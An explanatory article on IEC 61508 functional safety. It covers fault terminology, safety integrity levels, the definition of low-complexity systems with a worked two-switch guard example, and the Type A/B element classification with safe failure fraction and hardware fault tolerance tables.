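# Low-complexity systems in IEC 61508, and systems whose faults are not fully known

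## What is functional safety, and what does IEC 61508 mean by a fault?

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable electronic (E/E/PE) technology. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in the late 1990s. Its introductory guide, IEC (2004), lists applications including emergency shutdown in chemical plants, railway signalling, dose control in radiotherapy machines and guard interlocks on machinery. Committees in individual industries base their own standards on it. Its seven parts cover general requirements, system and hardware requirements, software requirements, definitions, example methods for setting safety integrity levels (grades of required reliability), guidelines for applying the second and third parts, and an overview of techniques. The current edition dates from 2010, and IEC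 is replacing it. The standards catalogue Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists voting as closing on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page says publication is expected in early 2027.

According to IEC, E/E/PE systems are usually complex, and in practice nobody can determine every way they may fail or test all their possible behaviour. Much of the standard deals with this difficulty. IEC treats low-complexity systems differently, because the failure modes of each component are well defined and engineers can completely determine how the system behaves under fault. Deciding whether a system is low-complexity requires knowing what counts as a fault, a failure and a failure mode, and those terms depend on the idea of a safety function.

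### A guard that stops a motor

The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator lifts the cover to clean the blade. As the cover rises, a switch opens an electrical circuit, which cuts the power to the motor and applies a brake.

The machine with its blade is the equipment under control. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, reads that term broadly enough to include the flow of traffic along a road, since the essential property of the equipment is that it is hazardous. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. Here the function is cutting the power and braking the blade, and the event is a hand touching the moving blade. The interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors (heavy-duty relays that connect the motor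 to its supply), the motor and the brake perform this function together, so they form the safety-related system. The ordinary controller that starts the machine and sets its speed is safety-related only if it also carries out safety functions.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on systems responding correctly to their inputs. A sensor in a motor's windings that switches the motor off before it overheats is one example. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not act in response to an input.

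Two analyses produce the requirements for the guard. A hazard analysis establishes what has to happen. In the example, the brake must act once the cover has risen 5 mm, and the blade must stop within one second. A risk assessment establishes how dependable that action must be, based on the severity of the injury (an amputated hand or a bruise) and how often somebody lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). IEC combines the two into a single requirement and assigns it safety integrity level 2. Engineers must determine such requirements fully before they design the system, which is easy for a cover and a blade.

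Dependability is only half of the matter, and Fowler sets out the other half in a short equation. Let δR(max) be the reduction in risk that a safety function would bring if it never failed. What it brings in service is

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c)

where δR(l) is the risk that returns when the function is lost, as when the blade keeps turning under a raised cover, and δR(c) is the new risk that comes from corrupt operation, as when an airbag fires on an open road. The first term, δR(max), has nothing to do with failure. It depends on what the function does and how well it does it. If the blade takes its full permitted second to stop and a quick hand gets there in half a second, every component can work perfectly and the operator still loses a finger. Fowler complains that safety assessments in rail and air traffic management concentrate on the failure terms and neglect this one.

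### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of dependability for a safety function, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level corresponds to a band of target failure measures, which are the permitted probabilities or frequencies of dangerous failure. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the system unable to perform its safety function, and safe otherwise.

The measure depends on how often the equipment calls on the function. For a function that acts rarely, such as the emergency shutdown of a plant, the useful number is the probability that it fails when the moment comes. For one that acts often or all the time, the useful number is a frequency per hour. The encyclopaedia article *ISO 13849*, on a related standard for machinery, draws the line between low and high demand at once a year. Fowler combines the two sets of bands from Part 1 of the standard:

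| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

If operators lift the cover every day, the guard is in high demand. SIL 2 then means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running for one machine. Across a thousand such machines running continuously, the same limit allows almost nine dangerous failures a year. In low demand, SIL 2 means the function fails dangerously on fewer than one in a hundred demands.

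The level belongs to the safety function, so "SIL 2 switch" can properly mean only that the switch is capable of supporting functions up to that level. For a single system, IEC accepts no claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to a note in the fourth part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), these limits represent what is achievable at present for relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, and designers of non-complex systems may be able to do better.

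### Fault, error and failure

If the contact inside the guard's switch welds shut, the switch has a fault. The 2010 definition of a fault, which the automation consortium OPC Foundation reproduces almost word for word, is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform a required function. The machine may run like this for weeks without anyone noticing, as long as the cover stays down. When an operator lifts the cover, the circuit still registers it as closed. This is an error, which *Failures and failure analysis*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true or specified one. The motor keeps turning. This is a failure, which means that the required function is lost or the unit operates other than as required.

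NTNU treats a fault as the state that follows a failure, in which the item can no longer do its job, and the definition in the general electrotechnical vocabulary is similar. The definition in IEC 61508 is wider. It includes any condition that *may* cause a loss of function, so a system can have a fault and still work. This is more useful for software, because a programmer's mistake is in the product from the first day but may cause a failure only months later, or never.

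### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as a spring that fatigues or a contact that corrodes. Nobody can tell when a particular switch will go, but a large number of switches fail with some regularity, and engineers describe this by a failure rate. In the simplified form that NTNU uses,

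λ = E[N(t)] / t

where E[N(t)] is the expected number of failures in an interval of length t. If a thousand switches each run for a year, which makes 8.76 million hours, and four of them fail, the estimated rate is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Were all four failures dangerous, the switch alone would use up nearly half of what SIL 2 allows for the entire guard. Calculations of this kind are routine for hardware.

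A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in specification, design, manufacture or use. If a designer sizes the brake for too light a blade, every machine built to that design takes too long to stop, and fitting a new brake of the same type does not help. Only changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation removes the cause. Other examples in the ILO Encyclopaedia include faulty data entry by operators and a design error that appears only under a particular combination of inputs.

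Software faults are all systematic, and *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists them as such. A program has no material that wears out, and a sound processor given the same inputs and internal state produces the same result every time. A defect is therefore present in every copy, and reinstalling the program restores the defect too. Failures in service may look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive at irregular times, but the cause was fixed when somebody wrote the specification or the code.

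The SIL table sets numerical targets, but IEC concedes in the introduction to Part 4 that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". IEC instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, based on industrial experience and judgement. By convention, a developer who has met all the requirements of the standard may claim that the safety function achieves its target failure measure. The committee draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps this convention and still says that the probability cannot in general be quantified.

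In practice, the requirements are set out in tables that rate development techniques as not recommended, recommended or highly recommended for each SIL, with stricter demands at higher levels. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, examined this scheme in the first edition and found little evidence for the grades. He accepts that careful development probably yields better software, but nobody had shown that a specific technique leads to a specific level of quality, let alone to bands that differ by powers of ten. By his figures, typical safety-critical software had about one error per thousand lines, and the best organisations reached one in 25,000 by using formal methods, that is, mathematical specification and proof, throughout. Since it is rarely possible to predict what an undiscovered error will do, the cautious assumption is that any of them may cause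 a dangerous failure. Error counts like these are far from showing fewer than one such failure in ten million hours, as SIL 3 demands. The criticism is old, but the convention is still in use. A SIL figure for a system with software in it thus combines a calculated estimate for the hardware with a judgement about how the developers worked.

### Failure modes and how engineers list them

A failure mode is the way an item fails, whatever the cause. One item can have several. In NTNU's example, a valve that has to shut off a gas pipeline in an emergency may fail to close, leak when closed, close too slowly, close without a signal, or fail to reopen. A broken spring and sand in the valve cavity are different causes of the same mode, failure to close.

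Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way of using such lists. It works from the bottom up. The analyst takes each component in turn, writes down every way in which it could conceivably fail, looks for the causes, and traces what each mode would do to the rest of the system. Further columns record how someone could detect the failure, how often it occurs and how serious it is; with a ranking of this last kind the method becomes FMECA, the C standing for criticality. For the guard, the first rows might look like this:

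| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the system | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock switch | Contact stays closed when the cover rises | Motor keeps running | Dangerous |
| Interlock switch | Contact opens while the cover is down | Motor stops without need | Safe |
| Contactor | Main contacts weld together | Motor keeps its power after the switch has opened | Dangerous |
| Contactor | Coil burns out | Contacts open and the motor stops | Safe |
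| Brake | Lining wears thin | Blade takes longer than one second to stop | Dangerous |

A variant for safety systems adds diagnostics and failure rates. For each dangerous failure mode, the analyst asks whether an automatic test would find the fault. If it would, repair can begin soon after the fault appears; otherwise, the fault stays hidden until a periodic manual test or a real demand reveals it. NTNU names these dangerous undetected faults as a main reason safety functions are unavailable when needed.

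The result can be no more complete than the list of failure modes it is based on, even for simple mechanisms. Ladkin recounts the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in May 1991. A hydromechanical interlock was supposed to prevent the thrust reversers, which brake the aircraft on the runway, from deploying in flight. Nobody knew of any failure mode of that interlock until tests after the crash showed that its rubber seals grew brittle with age and shed hard particles, which could lodge in a valve and keep it from closing fully.

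### The three layers of a machine-learning component

Suppose the manufacturer now replaces the cover and its switch with a camera and a program that stops the motor when it recognises a hand near the blade. No programmer can write down what a hand looks like in every image, so the developers collect example images and use a training procedure to adjust a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's answers match the examples. A machine-learning component is one whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data in this way. If the developers freeze the parameters before use, the component does not continue to learn in service.

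Such a component has three layers, and the terms above fit some of them better than others. The processor is hardware. Its circuits and memory cells degrade, which causes random hardware failures at some rate, and it may also have design faults. A memory cell that sticks at the wrong value can corrupt a stored parameter, but that is still a hardware fault. The inference code is the program that reads the image, performs the arithmetic with the parameters and returns an answer. People wrote it, and other people can check it against a specification. If it confuses the image's red and blue channels, that is an ordinary systematic software fault.

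The fitted parameters are the third layer. Suppose the processor is sound and the inference code meets its specification, but the camera still misses a hand in a grey glove. If the parameters are frozen, an identical image will produce the same miss in every copy of the product. Replacing the processor will not help, but retraining may, and retraining is a change to the design. The failure is therefore classed as systematic because of its cause. The fault behind it is much harder to identify, because nothing has broken and usually no single parameter is abnormal in a way that an analyst could enter in the table.

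## When does IEC 61508 call a system low-complexity?

The guard on the rotating blade is close to IEC's own example. According to Omron's *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?*, which reproduces IEC's explanations from 2005, a typical low-complexity system has one or more limit switches that cut the power to an electric motor through one or more contactors, possibly with relays in between. A limit switch is one that a moving part operates when it reaches a set position, as the cover does when it rises.

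IEC 61508 calls a system low-complexity when the failure modes of each individual component are well defined and it is possible to determine completely how the system behaves under fault. The definition is in Part 4, at 3.4.3 in the 2010 edition and at 3.4.4 in the first. IEC still refers to 3.4.3 in the draft of the third edition.

### What the two conditions require

The condition on components applies to each one, so a single part with unclear failure modes disqualifies the whole system, however simple the rest is.

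The IEC gives no threshold for "well defined". A switch contact's failure modes are easy to define because the contact either stays closed when it should open or opens when it should stay closed. A failure mode can also be well defined for a part that wears gradually. A brake lining may be slightly worn or almost gone, but the failure mode "takes longer than one second to stop the blade" covers every degree of wear. Failure modes are harder to define for components that can fail in more ways than an analyst can list, or whose faults have effects that depend on what the component was doing at the time.

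Machinery engineers usually work from agreed lists of faults. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2024), an edition of IEC 62061, separately covers generic fault lists, product-specific lists, and fault exclusion, which is a justified decision to leave a fault out of the analysis. A failure mode is therefore well defined when engineers have good reason to trust the list. Engineers can still be wrong, as they were about the thrust-reverser interlock on the Lauda Air 767.

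The system's behaviour under fault must be such that it "can be completely determined". "Completely" means that testing a sample of faults is not enough. Even ten thousand successful fault tests do not meet the condition if there are other faults that neither the tests nor an analysis cover. "Can be" means that the analysis only has to be possible, although in practice the convincing way to show this is to complete it. Engineers can determine the behaviour on paper, by inserting faults on a test rig, or both. The definition sets no limit on how many faults an analyst must consider at once, so a cautious analyst also looks at combinations.

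A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A large railway signalling installation built from thousands of relays may contain only components with well-known failure modes, yet have too many combinations of them for anyone to work through. In the opposite case, a designer adds a simple timer that cuts the power whenever a poorly understood electronic controller stops sending pulses. The timer makes one kind of failure predictable from outside, but the controller's own failure modes remain undefined, so the system is not low-complexity. The designer may still have a good safety argument, but must make it under the full standard.

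What counts as a component is also partly a matter of choice. Someone could treat a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) as a single component with two failure modes, output wrongly on and output wrongly off. This short list omits most of what matters about the failures. The output may be wrong only after a certain sequence of inputs, or only for a few milliseconds, and nobody could work out when from the list alone.

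The definition does not specify who decides whether a system meets it. The developer classifies the system first. An assessor can then challenge that classification, because Part 1 of the standard requires a functional safety assessment and sets requirements for the assessors' independence.

### Two switches and two contactors

Suppose the designer of the guard uses two limit switches and two contactors. The switches are in series in the control circuit that feeds both contactors' coils, and the contactors' main contacts are in series in the motor's supply. With the cover down, both switches are closed, both coils have current and the motor can run. If either switch opens, both coils lose current, and if either contactor opens, the motor loses power.

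Give each component two failure modes. A switch can stick closed or stick open. A contactor's main contacts can weld together, or they can stay open because the coil has burnt out. Four components with two modes each give eight single faults:

| Fault | Cover down | Cover raised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 stuck closed | Motor runs normally | Switch 2 opens the circuit; motor stops |
| Switch 2 stuck closed | Motor runs normally | Switch 1 opens the circuit; motor stops |
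| Switch 1 stuck open | Motor cannot run | Motor stays off |
| Switch 2 stuck open | Motor cannot run | Motor stays off |
| Contactor 1 welded | Motor runs normally | Contactor 2 cuts the power; motor stops |
| Contactor 2 welded | Motor runs normally | Contactor 1 cuts the power; motor stops |
| Contactor 1 stays open | Motor cannot run | Motor stays off |
| Contactor 2 stays open | Motor cannot run | Motor stays off |

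None of the eight faults leaves the blade under power when the cover is up. Four stop production, so somebody will notice and repair them. The other four are harder to spot because the machine works normally with a stuck switch or a welded contactor, but from then on it relies on the partner of the failed part.

For two faults at once, the analyst chooses two of the four components, which gives six pairs, and combines the two modes of one with the two modes of the other. Six times four is 24. (A single contact cannot be stuck open and stuck closed at the same time, so no pair comes from the same component.) The outcomes are as follows:

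| Components with a fault | Double faults | Motor keeps power under a raised cover | Motor cannot run | Guard still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Both contactors | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One switch and one contactor | 16 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 2 | 18 | 4 |

Only two of the 24 pairs are dangerous: both switches stuck closed, and both contactors welded. The analyst can also list every possible state of the system. Each component is either sound or in one of its two failure modes, so there are 3⁴ = 81 states. In 12 of these the motor keeps its power with the cover raised, and all 12 include at least one of the two dangerous pairs. A careful engineer can check all 81 in an afternoon. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, took a similar view. According to *Unpacking IEC 61508*, an article by the electronic component maker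 Analog Devices, HSE considered a failure modes and effects analysis of a low-complexity system neither difficult nor onerous.

The number of fault combinations grows quickly with the number of components. For n components with m failure modes each, there are n × m single faults, m² × n(n − 1)/2 double faults and (m + 1)ⁿ states in all. Adding two relays to the guard raises the double faults from 24 to 60 and the states from 81 to 729, which are tedious but still possible to check. One kilobyte of computer memory has 8,192 cells. If each can stick at 0 or at 1, there are 16,384 single faults and about 134 million double faults, and the effect of each fault depends on what the program keeps in the affected cells.

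Even for the guard, the statement "no single fault is dangerous" holds only for the faults listed in the tables, which leave out the wiring. If something crushes the cable to the switches, the conductors on either side of the pair may touch. That single fault is dangerous because the coils will keep their current whatever the switches do. The designer can deal with it by running the two conductors in separate protected paths and arguing for a fault exclusion. The system remains low-complexity either way, since the ways cables fail are well known and the effect is easy to trace.

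### What the label brings

The practical benefit of the label is that a developer may leave out requirements of the standard that are unnecessary for a low-complexity system. Clause 4.2 of Part 1 allows this, as Omron's *How Does IEC 61508 Apply To Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related Systems?* explains, again in IEC's words from 2005. There must also be dependable field experience that gives enough confidence in the required safety integrity, and the developer must justify the exemption.

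The standard does not list which requirements may be omitted. The user has to decide and justify the choice. Omron repeats IEC's warning that the conditions are "very restrictive". IEC has kept the exemption in the draft third edition, still without a list. The clause is in the part of the standard on conformance, so a developer who justifies an exemption can still claim to conform.

Common relay circuits can accumulate the necessary field experience. By a standard statistical estimate, about three million hours without a dangerous failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, the limit for SIL 2. A thousand machines running continuously reach this total in just over four months. The estimate assumes that the machines are alike, that people use them in a similar way and that somebody notices every dangerous failure. The last assumption is weak for a guard with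 two switches. If one switch sticks closed, the other masks the fault, and nothing appears in the maintenance records. An operator may therefore report that the guard "has never failed" when it has been relying on one switch for years.

Analog Devices suggests that developers of low-complexity systems might leave out the rules about the development process. It argues that if the developer already knows all of an item's failure modes and their effects, how the item was developed probably matters little, although the item would have to be very simple. This is reasonable for some of the process rules, but a complete list of component faults does not show whether the requirements were right. If a guard's specification gives the blade too long to stop, the guard will pass every fault analysis and still injure people. Developers therefore still need the hazard analysis, the risk assessment and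 a test of the finished machine.

### The sentence about basic safety publications

A separate clause in the scope of Part 1 also mentions low-complexity systems. It concerns the standard's status as a basic safety publication, which is a general safety standard that IEC's technical committees use when they write standards for particular products. Under the draft of Part 4, committees must use basic safety publications, wherever applicable, when they prepare their own publications. Readers can easily misread the clause as excluding low-complexity systems from the standard.

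In the 2010 edition, this status does not apply in the context of low-complexity systems. A committee writing a standard for simple relay interlocks therefore does not have to base it on IEC 61508. A manufacturer can still apply IEC 61508 directly to such an interlock.

The draft of the third edition makes the misreading more likely. After the sentence about basic safety publications, IEC now writes that "this document does not apply" when referring to low-complexity systems, without mentioning the status. Taken literally, this would remove them from the standard, but the rest of the draft makes that reading hard to maintain. A note in the same scope of Part 1 refers to the exemption in clause 4.2, which would be unnecessary if the document did not apply. The same sentence also appears in the draft of Part 4, which defines low-complexity systems. If the wording remains in the published edition,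 manufacturers and assessors may well argue about it.

The draft of IEC 61508 excludes some systems outright, based on the integrity they need. It does not cover a single system that can achieve the tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1 to do it. A simple guard at SIL 2 is therefore still covered, but a complicated system may not be if it needs very little integrity.

### The 2002 proposal for simpler rules

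IEC did not specify which requirements a developer may drop, so HSE had a set of rules drawn up. HSE's *Proposal for requirements for low complexity safety related systems*, which Analog Devices dates to 2002, sets out a method for designing, integrating and validating simple systems such as relay interlocks on machinery. Its main rule limits the SIL a developer may claim based on hardware fault tolerance, the number of hardware faults a system can have without losing its safety function. The guard with two switches and two contactors can tolerate one. To simplify the calculations, the proposal also supplies conservative failure rates from generic data, so a small machine builder does not have to collect its own.

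HSE tested the scheme on 18 example circuits. For each, the researchers compared the SIL from the scheme with a SIL from numerical analysis. They did this for annual proof testing and for annual functional testing only, and accounted for common cause failure, in which one event disables several parts together.

The guard shows why these choices matter. A functional test consists of lifting the cover and watching the motor stop. It cannot reveal one switch stuck closed, because the other still opens the circuit. A proof test checks each switch separately and finds the fault. If the two switches fail independently, each at a rate λ, and a proof test every τ hours finds and repairs any stuck switch, the average frequency at which both end up stuck is approximately

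λ²τ

If the failure rate is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, as estimated earlier, and every failure leaves the switch stuck closed, annual proof tests give about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the owner does only functional tests for twenty years, the stuck switch stays in place all that time and the figure rises twentyfold, to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

If one in twenty failures has a cause that affects both switches, such as metal dust in a shared housing, these common cause failures add about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is twelve times the figure for independent failures under annual proof testing. All of these results are within the limit for SIL 2, but a designer who ignores common cause failures would greatly overestimate the benefit of a second switch.

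HSE concluded that its scheme was consistent with the target failure measures for the relevant SILs. The check was limited to 18 machinery circuits and used generic failure data for its numerical part, although HSE expected the principles to work in other sectors. It still shows that simpler rules are feasible for systems of this kind. More than twenty years later, IEC has not added such a list of reduced requirements to clause 4.2, and each user of the exemption still has to make the case from the beginning.

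### Simple and complex components in machinery

IEC 62061, the machinery standard, applies the same distinction to single components. In its first edition, from 2005, a component is low-complexity if its failure modes are well defined and engineers can completely define its behaviour under fault. If either condition is not met, the component is complex. The second edition still defines "complex component", at 3.2.8, and IEC says it updated that edition's definitions to align with Part 4 of IEC 61508.

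The distinction matters to machine builders because IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems. A note gives systems on chip and microcontroller boards as examples. IEC kept this exclusion when it amended the standard in March 2026. A machine builder can design a relay circuit under IEC 62061 alone. The builder can also buy a safety controller that contains a microcontroller and connect it to the machine, but the controller's designer has to use IEC 61508 or a standard linked to it.

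This test is cruder than the one in the definition, but easier to apply. The note classes all microcontroller boards as complex, so nobody has to argue about whether a particular board's failure modes are well defined. But a board running thirty lines of code gets the same treatment as one running thirty thousand.

### Complex as a remainder

IEC 61508 defines low-complexity systems but not complex ones. According to Analog Devices, any system that is not low-complexity counts as high-complexity. Complex systems may therefore have nothing in common except that they fail at least one of the two conditions for low complexity. They include a temperature controller with a small program, a relay installation too large to analyse and the control computer of a chemical plant. If a system is classed as complex, we know only that somebody could not finish the analysis needed to show that it was low-complexity,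 not how far they got or what stopped them.

Elsewhere IEC treats complexity as a matter of degree. In the introduction to Part 4, it recognises that applications cover "a wide range of complexity", and in the note on the lowest failure targets it refers to "relatively complex" and "non-complex" systems. It doesn't define where any of these terms begins or ends, and only "low complexity" has a definition that an assessor could apply.

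One complaint is that such a definition is of little use because it excludes most modern equipment. A system with even one microcontroller usually doesn't meet it, and safety systems without one are becoming rare. The Analog Devices article goes further, saying that its author has never found a definition of low or high complexity he agrees with, although various standards attempt one.

The definition serves mainly to identify the few systems that may qualify for the exemption in clause 4.2, so it is prudent to keep it narrow. If a developer wrongly treats a complicated controller as simple, people may rely on an analysis that misses dangerous faults, while the opposite mistake leads to extra work. Systems that don't meet the definition are still covered by the rest of the standard, most of which IEC wrote with them in mind.

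This defence is convincing for the exemption, but the complaint is stronger when people use the definition to classify systems in general. The manufacturer of a small controller with a few hundred lines of code and an excellent service record must follow the same standard as the designer of a far larger system, even though the controller is nearly simple. Part 2 provides some middle ground for hardware by classifying elements as Type A if they have known failure modes, known fault behaviour and dependable failure data, and as Type B otherwise.

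## What happens when the faults of a hardware element are only partly known?

Part 2 applies these types to elements, which are smaller than systems. *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010), a position paper from exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, reproduces the definition of an element as a component or group of components, within a subsystem, that performs one or more element safety functions. Typical elements are sensors, programmable controllers and final elements, which are the valves or contactors that act on the equipment. Designers may use an element even if they know only some of its faults, but to support the same SIL it usually needs better diagnostics or more redundancy than a fully understood one.

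### The three conditions for Type A

An element can count as Type A if, for the components that the safety function needs:

- a) the failure modes of all of them are well defined;
- b) engineers can completely determine how the element behaves under fault; and
- c) there are enough dependable failure data from field experience to support the claimed rates of detected and undetected dangerous failures.

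The final draft of the first edition of Part 2 (IEC, 1999) already contained these three conditions, and *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists the same ones for the 2010 edition. An element that fails any one of them is Type B.

The designer needs all three conditions to calculate how often the element will fail dangerously. If (a) is not met, the analysis may leave out some failures. If (b) is not met, the analyst can list a failure but cannot tell whether it is dangerous. If (c) is not met, the analyst knows that a failure is dangerous but not how often to expect it. As with low complexity, one unsuitable component puts the whole element in Type B if the safety function needs that component. A poorly understood display chip on a sensor does not count if the sensor can perform its safety function without the chip and a fault in the chip cannot interfere with that function.

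Lundteigen gives some rules of thumb. Switches, valves and electromechanical devices without programmed logic are generally Type A. A sensor that sends a plain analogue current signal may be Type A if industry has used it extensively. Controllers and smart sensors are usually Type B, especially smart sensors on a data network.

Conditions (a) and (b) are the low-complexity definition applied to an element instead of a system, and condition (c) is an extra requirement. As Analog Devices points out, every Type A item therefore meets the low-complexity definition, but a low-complexity item without good evidence for its failure rate is not Type A. A newly designed relay may have only a few failure modes, all obvious, and still be Type B because nobody has used it for long enough. A microprocessor is also Type B, but for a very different reason.

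Analog Devices also reports HSE's suggestion that a failure modes and effects analysis can satisfy condition (c). This is reasonable for a new arrangement of familiar parts, because the analyst can look up their failure rates. It does not help much with a new kind of part, because the analysis needs a failure rate that the analyst may not be able to look up.

### Safe failure fraction and hardware fault tolerance

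The type alone does not determine what an element can support. Part 2 combines it with two other properties. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of an element's failure rate that is either safe or dangerous but detected:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss.

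According to Lundteigen, a safe failure counts only if it brings about the safe state, and a detected dangerous failure counts only if the detection forces the equipment into that state or somebody resolves the failure quickly compared with the time available to deal with a hazardous event. For a high-demand function with no redundancy, IEC normally requires the diagnostic test and the resulting shutdown to fit within the process safety time, which is the interval between an equipment failure and the accident it could cause. A daily self-test is therefore of little use for a blade that a hand can reach in half a second.

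The other property is hardware fault tolerance (HFT), which HSE's scheme for simple systems also used. With an HFT of N, it takes N + 1 faults to lose the safety function. NTNU explains that a group of n channels that needs k of them to work has an HFT of n − k. Three sensors, two of which must agree, therefore have an HFT of 1, as do the guard's two switches.

Diagnostics do not raise the HFT, however good they are. If one fault directly causes others, they all count as a single fault. The designer may use fault exclusion here too, such as for a mechanical linkage that is very unlikely to break.

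### Route 1H

The 2010 edition offers two ways of limiting the SIL that a designer may claim for hardware, which IEC calls Route 1H and Route 2H. Route 1H uses the type, the SFF and the HFT. Lundteigen gives the following values from the 2010 edition, and they are the same as in the 1999 draft:

| SFF | Type A, HFT 0 | Type A, HFT 1 | Type A, HFT 2 | Type B, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 1 | Type B, HFT 2 |
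|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The maximum SIL allowed for a Type B element is at most one level lower than for a Type A element with the same SFF and hardware fault tolerance, and there is no difference when the SFF is 99% or more. These are upper limits, so the designer must still calculate the probability or frequency of dangerous failure and meet the target for the SIL.

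The table also shows one reason the guard, which needs SIL 2, has a second switch. If a switch without diagnostics sticks closed as often as it sticks open, its SFF is 50%. A Type A element with that SFF supports SIL 1 on its own and SIL 2 as one of a pair.

Now take a sensor with 400 safe, 450 dangerous detected and 150 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours:

SFF = (400 + 450) / (400 + 450 + 150) = 850 / 1,000 = 85%

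Without redundancy, this sensor supports SIL 2 if it is Type A and SIL 1 if it is Type B. Suppose the safety function is in low demand and a complete proof test takes place once a year. An undetected failure lasts on average half a year before the test finds it, so the average probability that one is present is about

λDU × τ / 2 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁴

where τ is the interval between proof tests in hours. This is in the range for SIL 3. The calculation alone would therefore allow a claim two levels higher than Route 1H allows for a Type B sensor.

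A designer who needs SIL 2 from the Type B version has two options. One is a second sensor, which raises the HFT to 1. The other is better diagnostics. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the diagnostics detect, here 450 out of 600, or 75%. If the total rates stay the same and only the coverage changes, the limits without redundancy are as follows:

| Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous undetected, per billion hours | SFF | Limit as Type A | Limit as Type B |
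|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 40% | SIL 1 | Not allowed |
| 60% | 240 | 76% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 75% | 150 | 85% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 60 | 94% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 6 | 99.4% | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

When the elements of a safety function form a single chain, the element with the lowest SIL limit sets the limit for the whole function. When channels work in parallel, the designer takes the highest limit among them and adds one level for each fault the structure tolerates. Lundteigen gives an example with three parallel channels of Type B devices, none of which supports more than SIL 2 alone. The structure tolerates two faults, so the limit rises to SIL 4.

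### Why a microcontroller is Type B

A microcontroller fails at least one of the first two conditions. Lundteigen says a controller, including its software, is too complex for anyone to determine with certainty all its failure modes and its behaviour in every situation. IEC's 1999 draft says nobody can list every physical cause of failure in complex hardware, because the link between a fault and the failure it causes is often hard to establish, and because the emphasis shifts from random to systematic failures in complex hardware and software.

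IEC therefore prescribes fault models, which are simplified descriptions of what may go wrong in each part of the hardware. The developer does not have to find out how a transistor deep inside the chip might break, but has to assume certain effects and show that the diagnostics detect them. The list of effects grows with the coverage that the developer claims. For a processor, the 1999 draft includes these:

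| Part of the processor | Low coverage (60%) | Medium coverage (90%) | High coverage (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and internal memory | Data or addresses stuck at one value | Also open circuits and short circuits between lines | Also memory cells that affect one another, and missing, wrong or multiple addressing |
| Instruction coding and execution | Wrong coding or no execution | Wrong coding or wrong execution | No definite failure assumption |

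In the last entry, for the highest coverage, IEC no longer specifies which failures of execution to assume, so the developer needs a diagnostic that does not depend on a list of failures.

A comparator, for example, checks the outputs of two processors against each other and reacts to any difference, whatever the cause. IEC accepts that a comparator can reach high coverage, depending on the quality of the comparison. It accepts only low coverage for a software self-test with a limited number of test patterns, and medium coverage for a more thorough self-test that moves a single bit through the registers. For memory, it accepts only low coverage for a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a word is odd or even, because two flipped bits leave the parity unchanged. A suitable error-correcting code can reach high coverage.

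The coverage figures are still partly a convention. A chip may fail in a way that the fault models omit, and the diagnostics may miss it even though the calculation uses a coverage figure of 90%. This weakness mainly affects Type B elements, for which designers rely most on diagnostics. However, fault models give developers and assessors specific faults to test for, which a requirement to consider every possible fault would not.

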